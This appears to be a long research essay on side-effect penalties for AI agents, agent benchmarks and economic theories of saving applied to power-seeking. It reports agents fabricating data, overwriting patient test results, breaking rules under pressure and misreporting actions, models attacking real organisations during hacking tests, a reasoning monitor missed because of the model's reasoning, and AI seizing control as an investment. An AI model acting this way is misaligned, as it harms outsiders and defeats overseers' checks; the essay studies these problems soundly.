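A designer can't list every kind of damage in advance, so researchers have looked for an impact penalty that covers side effects nobody listed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide the problem into two choices. One is the baseline, the state against which the penalty measures change. The other is the deviation measure, which says how far the present state is from the baseline. At each step the agent receives

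r(s_t, a_t) − β d(s_(t+1); s'_(t+1))

where r is the reward for the task, s' is the baseline state, d is the deviation and β sets the strength of the penalty. Walking through a vase saves an agent only a little time, so a moderate β makes it walk around. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but the reward for the omelette can outweigh the same penalty. A flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette.

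A simple deviation measure asks whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. The trouble is that every irreversible action then costs the same, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability instead asks how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be the highest expected value of γ_r^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y and γ_r is a discount factor. With n possible states x, the measure is

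d(s_t; s'_t) = (1/n) Σ_x max(R(s'_t; x) − R(s_t; x), 0)

A room has four states if the agent can stand in two places and a vase is either whole or permanently broken. The agent can reach all four while the vase is whole, but only two after it breaks. Without discounting, the penalty for breaking it is 2/4, or 0.5. With two vases there are eight states, and the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one and 0.75 for breaking both. The penalty still grows more slowly than the damage, because each further broken vase adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most.

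Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions alongside its task. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total discounted reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then did its best for that goal. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

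PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

and the agent's reward is

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

Suppose an agent could earn 10 and 8 on two auxiliary goals after doing nothing, but 4 and 9 after pushing a crate. The changes add up to 6 + 1 = 7, and dividing by 18, the total after doing nothing, gives a penalty of about 0.39. With λ at 0.67, pushing the crate lowers the agent's reward by about 0.26. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. In one small world, five random reward functions were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner.

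Because the penalty uses an absolute value, the agent is also penalized for becoming *more* able to achieve the auxiliary goals. This is deliberate, since an agent that disables its off switch gains the ability to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on gains can also discourage desirable changes.

Neither relative reachability nor attainable utility preservation measures harm directly. If the robot can fetch an identical vase, breaking the first one puts no state out of reach, and undiscounted relative reachability gives no penalty from step 2 onwards. If γ_r is 0.99 and fetching the new vase takes ten steps, the penalty is about a tenth of the penalty for an irreplaceable vase. An AI that cut off a town's water for three months but kept the valves in working order would also receive little or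 no penalty, regardless of how much the residents suffered. Attainable utility preservation would penalise the loss in attainable reward for the auxiliary goals during the interruption, which is usually small compared with the total reward still attainable.

### Three baselines

Using the starting state as the baseline penalizes the agent for every change, including changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to show this. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square elsewhere, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. Once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi, so it avoids the penalty by taking the dish off the belt first. Preventing a change in this way is called interference.

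The inaction baseline removes that incentive by comparing the present state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for it. In a second world, the belt carries a vase that will fall off and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after the rescue the agent is penalized at every step for the difference between a whole vase and a broken one. To avoid further penalties, it collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

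The stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing it. But an agent that puts a vase on a belt has not broken anything yet, and by the time the vase falls, the fall is part of the baseline, so the agent is not penalized for it. Designers can deal with this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing more, both with and without its latest action, and penalizing the difference.

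That correction misses some delayed effects, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) show in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In their example, an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Opening the door incurs a penalty for the vase, since the simulation predicts that it will break. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's penalty. The inaction baseline would give the agent a reason to close the door, because the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home.

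Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both return the world to the course it would have taken without the agent. People want the door closed because that undoes a harm, but they object to putting the vase back because that undoes a benefit. A penalty can't distinguish the two without information about which effects people want, so the choice of baseline only determines which mistake the agent makes.

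"Doing nothing" can also be a poor standard. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) note that the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add in *SafeLife 1.0* that such an agent might conclude that the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel.

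### Which designs passed

Turner and colleagues tested versions of their method in five small worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The full version uses the stepwise baseline, penalizes both gains and losses, and simulates later effects.

| Design | Crate | Person | Off switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
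|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, full version | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Same, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Same, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Same, charging only for losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Same, without simulating later effects | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
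| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The relative reachability agent failed twice, but it also used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests with their design choices.

The 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues partly bear this out. They scored each agent from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best possible result. In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it had no reason to touch the dish and only sometimes did. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the inaction and stepwise baselines. In the world with the rescued vase, discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline, but every measure did well with the stepwise baseline. In a world where the agent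 can push a box into a corner, the simple measure of whether the agent can return to the baseline state scored 0 with every baseline, because all the routes to the goal were irreversible, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

With undiscounted relative reachability, the agent avoided offsetting even under the inaction baseline. This penalty applies only to irreversible losses, and lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent has nothing to offset. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left the off switch alone under every penalty with the starting-state baseline, but in Turner and colleagues' version with that baseline, the agent disabled the switch. Results in worlds this small can depend on implementation details.

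Krakovna and colleagues also chose β by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best score on a hidden performance measure, which a designer outside the laboratory wouldn't have. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a penalty so strong that the agent does nothing useful, then weakening it until the agent completes the task. This is safer than starting with a weak penalty, but someone still has to notice whether the last reduction allowed a side effect.

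### Keeping the next task possible

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues derives a penalty from a reason to care about side effects: people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. If it has broken the vase, it can't put flowers in it. The agent therefore gets an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks:

r_aux(s_T) = β D(s_T) Σ_i F(i) V_i(s_T)

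F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. V_i(s_T) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i from its present state. The weight D is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ at every earlier step, because the method assumes a 1 − γ chance that the current task ends at that step.

This weighting puts most of the emphasis on the end state. At γ = 0.99, each earlier step has a weight of 0.01 and the final step has a weight of 1. Seven steps with a broken vase therefore count for at most 7% as much as the same loss at the end, and much less if the agent can replace the vase quickly.

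On its own, this reward leads to interference. The next task might involve the sushi, so the agent takes the dish away from the person who is about to eat it. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by simulating a second agent that has done nothing since the start. In a world without chance, the value of each future task becomes

min(V_i(s_T), V_i(s'_T))

where s'_T is the second agent's state. The agent now gains nothing by preserving a task that would have become impossible anyway. They prove that in such worlds doing nothing always earns at least as much of the extra reward as any other policy, so the agent has no incentive to interfere.

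The table shows the average number of unwanted events per attempt. In the puzzle, the agent collects two coins and can trap two boxes against walls to reach the coins faster.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
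| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent rewarded for being able to return loses that reward when it picks up the first coin and no longer has a reason to be careful. The exact future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three coins. The neural network could handle the puzzle and trapped an average of 1.04 boxes, compared with 3 when there was no extra reward. These experiments did not include the rescued vase. In worlds without chance, the future-task method gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. The discounted form of that measure led to offsetting, so the future-task agent might also put the vase back.

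### When the true goal comes later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, ask what problem such penalties solve. They imagine an assistant that doesn't yet know its true goal. A person will reveal the goal at some time t, and until then the assistant has only a probability for each possible reward function R. Let R̄ be the average of those functions, weighted by probability. The assistant's expected score is

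(1 − γ) E[Σ_(i=0 to t) γ^i R̄(s_i)] + E[γ^(t+1) POWER(s_t)]

The first term adds up the average reward on the way to the reveal. In the second term, POWER(s_t) is how well the assistant could do from state s_t on a typical goal from the list. So a good assistant balances acting on its best guess about what people want now against staying able to do whatever they turn out to want later. The right penalty for a side effect is how much it reduces that ability at the moment of the reveal.

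In the robot example, the reveal comes at step 10, when a new vase is already in place. POWER depends only on the state at that step, so the seven steps with a broken vase can affect the score only through R̄. Turner and colleagues prove that if R̄ is the same in every state, the best policy before the reveal maximises the ability term alone. In that case, the broken vase does not lower the score.

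The mathematics is correct. An assistant that thinks people are as likely to hate vases as to love them has no reason to expect a broken one to be bad. But designers usually know more than that, such as that residents dislike going without water. Unless the designers build this into R̄, the assistant may cut off the water supply in February as long as it can do anything people ask in March.

Making the time of the reveal unpredictable only partly solves the problem. If the reveal has a 10 percent chance of coming at each step, it has about a 47 percent chance of falling between steps 2 and 8, while the vase is broken, so the robot has some reason not to break it. But the objective still scores the robot's own ability to achieve things, rather than what anyone suffered. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent trying to keep its abilities might stop people from correcting it.

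Researchers compared a cautious agent, which used attainable utility preservation, with an ordinary agent by revealing a goal at step 10. Over 1,000 random goals, the cautious agent did better 78 percent of the time in the world with the crate, but only 49 percent of the time in the world with the person. The researchers don't know why the results differ. The cautious agent did far better in both worlds when the true goal included a penalty for the side effect, and only slightly worse when the true goal was the exact opposite.

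### Damage that heals before the count

Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife benchmark tests for side effects in a much more dynamic world. It runs on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid, adding and removing cells. It earns 1 point for each unwanted red cell it removes, 3 for each new cell in a blue goal area, and 1 for reaching the exit. Its reward at each step is the change in the board's value, so the rewards telescope as in potential shaping, and their total, apart from the point for exiting, depends only on the first and last boards. Fragile green patterns near the goals carry no reward or penalty.

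The benchmark measures side effects only after the agent has finished. It runs the world for 1,000 more steps from the board the agent left, does the same for a copy in which the agent never acted, and compares the average positions of the green cells in the two. The score is roughly the least amount of moving, adding and removing needed to turn one arrangement into the other. A green cell that has moved by one square adds about 0.2 to the score, and a missing one adds 1.

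Letting the world run on after the agent leaves catches damage that spreads later, which a snapshot at the exit would miss. But if the agent destroys a stable pattern and rebuilds it before the exit, the measure is zero. Wainwright and Eckersley designed some levels so that the agent has to pass through either patterns that regrow after a disturbance or patterns that don't, and they count disturbing the ones that regrow as the safe choice. This is reasonable for coloured cells, because nothing is lost while they are gone.

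In SafeLife, agents trained with a standard algorithm did the tasks well but caused large side effects, and a simple penalty helped only in limited cases. SafeLife can also supply a penalty at every step, which *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used to train a separate safety agent that can be reused on other tasks. Attainable utility preservation needs changes to work at this scale, because learning how well an agent could do on many random goals would take an enormous amount of experience. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used a single auxiliary goal instead.

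### A total budget and a limit at each moment

A penalty always has a price. If finishing the task is worth enough, the agent will pay. Designers who don't want to sell certain harms at any price can set a constraint instead, and they again have to choose between the whole path and each moment. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the two forms as

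E[Σ_t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ B

c(s_t, a_t) ≤ τ_t for every t

where c is the harm done at one step, B is a total budget and τ_t is the limit at step t.

A budget on total harm keeps small harms from adding up to too much, while a limit on each step rules out severe harm at any one moment. Suppose the budget is 10 and the limit is 3. Harms of 0, 0, 9 and 0 over four steps are within the budget, but the third step breaks the limit. If the harms are instead 3, 3, 3 and 3, every step is within the limit, but the total of 12 exceeds the budget.

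Under either rule, as with a sum of wellbeing, a later repair doesn't cancel earlier harm. Because c is never negative, benefits elsewhere can't outweigh the harm either. If harm in the water example is the amount by which wellbeing falls below 5, the plan that cuts off the supply for one quarter, with wellbeing of 6, 1, 6 and 6, does harm of 0, 4, 0 and 0, so it passes the budget but fails the limit. The robot's broken vase, at 1 point per step for seven steps, passes both, so these rules protect people only to the extent that the harm scores reflect what people object to.

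A budget on the *expected* total is weaker still. A plan with a 10 percent chance of doing 90 points of harm has an expected total of 9 and passes. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) requires the expected harm at every step to stay within that step's limit, so low harm at one step can't offset high harm at another, but it still averages across possible runs. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims to keep each individual run within the limit with high probability. It adds the highest harm so far to the state, the same technique that turned the worst-quarter rule into an end-state objective.

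Limits at each moment are harder to satisfy. Sometimes every available action breaks one, as when a burst pipe forces a choice between flooding a street and cutting off a hospital's water. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) assumes that a safe policy exists from the starting state, but the agent doesn't know which one. The agent may break the limits while learning, but the method adds every excess to a total that harmless steps don't reduce. The 2026 paper on runtime control combines the two rules by deriving each step's limit from the remaining budget and the remaining time. If it divided a budget of 10 evenly over four steps, the first limit would be 2.5, and the harm of 9 would never be allowed.

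### Agents judged by the final database

Many tests of AI agents check only the end state. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) describes the usual method for agents that handle customer requests, in which a program compares the database after the conversation with the one a correct solution would have produced. This method is objective, takes little effort, and accepts any route to the right result.

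In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) evaluated how agents behaved during a task as well as the outcome. They ran three models released in 2025 on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of an airline or an online shop under a written policy. GPT-5, one of the three, then checked every transcript, including its own, for whether the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. A run counted as a clean success only if it passed the benchmark's own test and all six checks.

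| Model | Shop, benchmark score | Shop, clean successes | Airline, benchmark score | Airline, clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the model, 27 to 78 percent of successes involved a violation. In the shop tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the benchmark but lower when only successes without violations counted. Mistral miscalculated refunds and made up flight details, while GPT-5 repeatedly promised a customer it would do something and then didn't. The researchers checked by hand all 131 airline successes flagged for violations and confirmed at least about 94 percent for each model. A model can therefore leave the database correct after telling a customer something false. The checks treat every violation alike, so the figures don't measure how many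 customers came to real harm.

In other experiments, breaking a rule is the easiest way to succeed. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave 12 models 40 tasks, each with a performance target. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. Another 25 had a test result of 10.5, just over the cut-off of 10. One model decided without evidence that these were data entry errors and overwrote the results with lower ones. Across all tasks, the share of runs with a violation ranged from 0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20. Grok's rate was still 56.4 percent when the instructions stated the target without demanding it.

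The agent in the clinical trial would pass a check that only counted invitations, but comparing the final patient records with the originals would expose what it did. The failure therefore comes from checking too little of the end state rather than from relying on the end state.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 97 office scenarios where nobody is available to ask and the agent can't finish the job without breaking a rule, such as paying an invoice that still lacks a signature. The best honest result falls slightly short of the goal, so a score based on completion would rank breaking the rule above keeping it. In some runs, the software instructed the agent to finish the task and prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early.

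Averaged over 12 open models, this pressure raised violations of rules in internal documents from 32.2 to 43.6 percent. When the user had stated the same rule in the instructions, the rates were 4.7 and 8.5 percent. Agents rarely broke a rule because they had missed it. In 98.3 percent of the violations under pressure that involved a document, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool, and in 89 percent of a sample, the agent had written the rule down before acting. Rates ranged from 1.0 percent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b, so pressure to finish doesn't lead every model to break rules.

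### Harm that the record of the path misses

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives evaluators a reason not to rely on the path alone. In its illustration, an agent emails a slide deck to a group, as its user asked. The log looks routine, but the group includes an address outside the organisation, and an evaluator would have to look up the membership to find the leak.

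In one study, one judge saw the log of what an agent did and said, while another judge, using the same model, could inspect the files and records the agent left behind. Of 127 harms on which both gave a verdict, both judges caught 66, only the end-state judge caught 33, only the log judge caught 10, and neither caught 18. Flagging a run when either judge objected caught 86 percent of these harms, compared with 78 percent for the end-state judge and 60 percent for the log judge. Giving a single judge both kinds of evidence worked less well than using two judges, because the single judge investigated less. Inspecting the end state also produced more false alarms, on 14 of 86 harmless runs compared with 6 for the log.

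These results are consistent with the case for scoring paths, because a log of messages and commands records only part of the world's path, and the end state can hold evidence of what happened earlier. In 8 of the 10 cases that only the log revealed, the agent had gone along with a harmful instruction but changed nothing in the world. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) pairs a script that checks the final state with a judge of the agent's thoughts and actions because the judge can catch unsafe attempts like these, which have no effect. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes a separate pass over each run to look for side effects nobody requested, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. These almost always make the outcome count as a failure, but they lower the process score only in proportion to their seriousness.

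### Reckless means in security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into the systems of real organisations. The models were taking hacking tests that required them to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. Anthropic had explained in July that the tests prescribed no particular method. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

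The models' goal was to find a secret, so it did not penalize harm to outsiders. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security firm's database.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault. It found recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that their surroundings were real. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through with clearer signs that it was on the real internet, it acknowledged possible harm more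 readily but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

Anthropic found no single cause, no goals beyond the assigned task, and no attempt to hide anything. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, so the incidents are not evidence that rewarding results made the models reckless. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

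Anthropic also checked its monitors and found that those that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But a newer monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the whole environment as simulated.

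## Sacrificing the present for a better finish

Suppose an AI manages a village's grain for three seasons, starting with one unit. Each season the villagers eat some and the AI plants the rest, which doubles by the next season. If the villagers eat c_1, c_2 and c_3, the stock after the third harvest is

8 − 8c_1 − 4c_2 − 2c_3

Eating a unit in the first season therefore leaves eight fewer units at the end, while eating one in the third season leaves two fewer. The table shows the best plan under each of five objectives.

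| Objective | Season 1 | Season 2 | Season 3 | Final stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final stock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total eaten | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum of logarithms | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 0 |
| Sum of logarithms, γ = 1/2 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 0 |
| Sum of logarithms, including the final stock | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

An AI scored only on the final stock starves the village for three seasons. Scoring it on the total amount the villagers eat is hardly better, because a unit of stock saved in the first season could become four in the third. The AI therefore lets nobody eat for two seasons and serves everything in the third. An end-state objective that scored only the last season's meals would lead to the same plan.

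A logarithm rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles, so extra food is worth more to people who have little. Eating nothing scores minus infinity. With this objective, the AI sets aside a third of the original grain for each season, and the grain saved for later seasons grows in the meantime. If each season counts half as much as the one before, the shares become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the meals are equal after growth. The worst-quarter rule from the water example would also choose these equal meals, since 4/7 of the original grain is the most the village can eat in every season.

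So an AI can sacrifice the present even without an end-state objective. It will do so if it is patient enough for growth to outweigh delay and its objective gives no weight to whether people eat evenly across seasons. A longer horizon makes the early seasons leaner even when the objective rewards evenness. For example, maximizing the undiscounted sum of logarithms over ten seasons gives the villagers 0.1 in the first season and 51.2 in the last.

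The AI also leaves the granary empty when it maximizes the sums, because it has no reason to plant grain that nobody will eat before scoring stops. If the score also includes the logarithm of the final stock, as in the last row, the AI leaves 2 units for whoever comes next. The designer then has to decide how much the leftover grain is worth.

### Ramsey's rule and the turnpike

Economists have studied this problem for about a century. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. Attanasio, in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, credits the paper with ideas that later developed into the theory of optimal growth.

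Ramsey assumed that enjoyments at different times can be added up, and declined to discount later ones. Discounting, Ramsey wrote, is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". An undiscounted sum over an endless future can be infinite, so Ramsey looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from "Bliss", the highest rate of enjoyment the economy can approach. The solution is

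rate of saving × marginal utility of spending = Bliss − present enjoyment

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave Ramsey a simple explanation of the rule. If a nation saves z pounds a year, spending one more pound delays its approach to Bliss by 1/z of a year. The resulting loss is the present shortfall divided by z, and on the best plan this loss equals the enjoyment the pound buys.

In Ramsey's illustration, a family has £500 a year. Bliss is worth 8 units of enjoyment a year and spending £200 is worth 3, so the shortfall is 5. At £200, an extra pound adds about 1/60 of a unit, and 300 times 1/60 is also 5, so the family should save £300 and live on £200. Ramsey admitted this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. The calculation leaves out wars and earthquakes that might destroy the savings, which Ramsey considered its most serious omission.

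Ramsey also considered a person who lives for a fixed time and must leave a certain sum to their heirs. If the life is long enough, the best plan is to save first and spend freely later, which Ramsey called "splashing". The undiscounted sums in the grain example have the same pattern.

In 1958, Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow published a result about plans judged only by the capital left at the end. Suppose the final score counts only sheep. A flock grows by 10 percent a year, grain doubles every year, and exchanging one for the other loses half the value each way. A planner who starts with 100 sheep can keep the flock, or exchange it for grain and switch back to sheep in the last year.

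| Years | Keep the sheep | Switch to grain and back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | 100 |
| 3 | 133 | 200 |
| 10 | 259 | 25,600 |

If a plan runs for three years or longer and only the final number of sheep counts, the best plan is to get rid of the sheep first and acquire others by the end. A planner who wanted timber at the end might spend the same years growing grain.

The general theorem concerns economies with many goods, where one mix lets all the stocks grow together at the fastest possible rate. A long enough plan stays close to that mix most of the time, whatever mix it has to start and end with. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip will similarly take a detour to reach a fast road. Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, examined how much of the theory still holds when production possibilities change over time.

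Over the following decade, economists extended the theory from final capital to sums of consumption like Ramsey's, according to Khan and Piazza's *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry* (2009). *Optimal Growth*, an introduction to these models, explains that the longer a plan with fixed endpoints runs, the more it resembles the best plan for an endless future. Khan and Piazza prove a version for forests. Even a planner who must return a forest to its original state will, over a long enough period, keep it near its maximum sustainable yield most of the time.

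A requirement on the final state therefore puts few limits on what happens in the years before it. An AI that has to hand power back at the end of its plan is in a similar position to the forester.

### Discounting as a remedy

Discounting can reduce these sacrifices. With the sum of logarithms, a discount factor of 1/2 lowers the share of grain planted in the first season from 2/3 to 3/7. If scoring never stops, the AI with this discount factor serves half a unit every season and the stock stays at 1. Discounting can also reflect real risks. If a fire may destroy the granary, grain for a later season is worth less than grain today.

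But a discount has to match the rate of growth to have this effect. When the AI maximises the plain total, it still waits until the last season if γ is above 1/2, and serves everything at once if γ is below 1/2. When it maximises the sum of logarithms, its plan changes more gradually with γ. Over an endless future, the villagers eat a share 1 − γ of the stock each season. At γ = 0.9, they get only a tenth of a unit in the first season. At γ = 0.4, they start with 0.6, but their meals then shrink by a fifth every season, so the AI sacrifices the future to the present.

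Ramsey similarly found that, with a constant interest rate, the share of income to save depends on the ratio of the discount rate to the interest rate. A designer who doesn't know how fast an AI's resources will grow can't choose a discount rate that reliably prevents large sacrifices.

If the finishing date is fixed, discounting doesn't change how a pure end-state objective ranks plans, because it multiplies every plan's score by the same number. The plan that starves the village for three seasons still ranks first. If the AI can choose when to finish, discounting gives it a reason to finish sooner, which may or may not reduce the harm along the way.

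Discounting also reduces the weight given to delayed harm. At γ = 1/2, a famine ten seasons away counts for less than a thousandth of the same famine today. Even a low discount rate has large effects over long periods. Ramsey gave the example of a rate that halves the value of an enjoyment a hundred years away and quarters it at two hundred.

A designer might discount the near future steeply and the distant future gently. Ramsey saw that this leads to inconsistent plans. Someone planning in 1928 would compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050 at the gentle rate, but people alive in 2000 would compare them at the steep rate and abandon the 1928 plan. An AI that expected to abandon its plan in this way might try to prevent its later self from doing so.

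Valuing evenness addresses the villagers' starvation more directly, but it protects only the people and quantities included in the score. If the objective counts only one village's meals, the AI has no reason to leave grain for the next village.

### Control as an investment

An AI can invest in machines, money, computing power or freedom from interference just as it can invest in grain. Suppose it has ten days to make paperclips and one machine that makes one clip a day. Each day, it can either run all its machines or use them to double their number. If it expands for k days and then makes clips, it ends up with

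2^k × (10 − k)

Making clips from the first day produces 10 clips. The best plan is to expand for eight or nine days and then make clips, which produces 512. Because the clips last, the same plan is best whether the objective counts them at the end or adds up daily production.

A daily discount factor of 0.6 barely changes this. Clips made on the tenth day then count for about 1 percent as much as clips made on the first, but the AI still scores highest by spending seven days expanding. It makes clips from the start only if the discount factor is at most 0.5.

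Taking control from people can be an investment of the same kind. It may take effort, produce nothing at first and risk failure, but an AI that succeeds can do more afterwards and nobody can stop it. Cohen and colleagues warn about a special case, in which an AI secures the source of its reward. An objective that counts only clips gives no weight to what people lose, whether it scores the last day or every day. A sum that includes people's wellbeing counts the loss, but enough later production can outweigh it.

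In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a formal model of an AI that moves resources between regions of a universe to maximise an undiscounted sum. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes their simplest example, in which each region contains bits. The AI can gain a unit of energy by permanently scrambling an ordered bit, and use it to restore a spent bit elsewhere. If an ordered bit is worth 1 per step in the region where people live and 3 per step in another region, the AI gains 2 per step from each bit it takes from the people.

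Thorstad replies that the designers presumably choose these weights. If they gave the human region the larger weight, the AI would move resources towards people. The model therefore shows that an AI that cares too little about people will take their resources, but not that designers are likely to build one. Thorstad also notes that moral philosophers have long studied such trade-offs and proposed ways to limit them, including absolute constraints on action and caps on utility.

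### Which objectives favour keeping options open

Alex Turner compared how strongly different kinds of objective favour keeping options open. The agent in Turner's example looks at a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If its first move is to flip pixel 1, it "dies", meaning its later moves don't change what it sees. Any other first move leaves it in control.

For example, an agent might have an image of four pixels and an episode of five moves. After flipping pixel 1, the agent can see only one sequence of images. After flipping pixel 2, it has four moves left with four options each, so it can produce 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 different sequences.

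Suppose the objective gives each of the 257 sequences of images a different score, and we shuffle those scores among the sequences in every possible way. Dying beats flipping pixel 2 only when the single dead sequence gets the highest score, which happens in 1 of every 257 shuffles. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels and 50 moves, there are 10,000^49, or 10^196, sequences after flipping pixel 2, so dying is better in almost none of the shuffles.

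An agent with a reward for each state has fewer distinct futures to choose from. Turner assumes that the last image stays on the screen forever and that the agent maximises its average reward per step. As with the long-run average in the water example, the few rewards before the last image then don't affect the average, so the objective scores only that image. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) likewise treats agents that maximise average reward as maximising the utility of the last state.

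Four pixels can form 16 images, so Turner counts 16 living end states and 1 dead one. Staying alive is then best in 16 of every 17 shuffles. That figure is slightly too high if the agent has to flip a pixel at every step, because the number of moves then determines whether the number of black pixels is odd or even. Only 8 images are possible at the end in that case, so staying alive is best in 8 of every 9 shuffles.

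The incentive disappears if the objective scores the agent's moves as well as the images. A dead agent in this model can still make moves, although they change nothing, and each sequence of moves counts as a separate history. Each first move now leads to 256 histories, so half of the shuffles favour each move.

| What the objective scores | Futures after pixel 1 | Futures after pixel 2 | Shuffles that favour pixel 2 |
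|---|---|---|---|
| Last image | 1 | 16 | 94.1% |
| Every image | 1 | 256 | 99.6% |
| Every image and every move | 256 | 256 | 50% |

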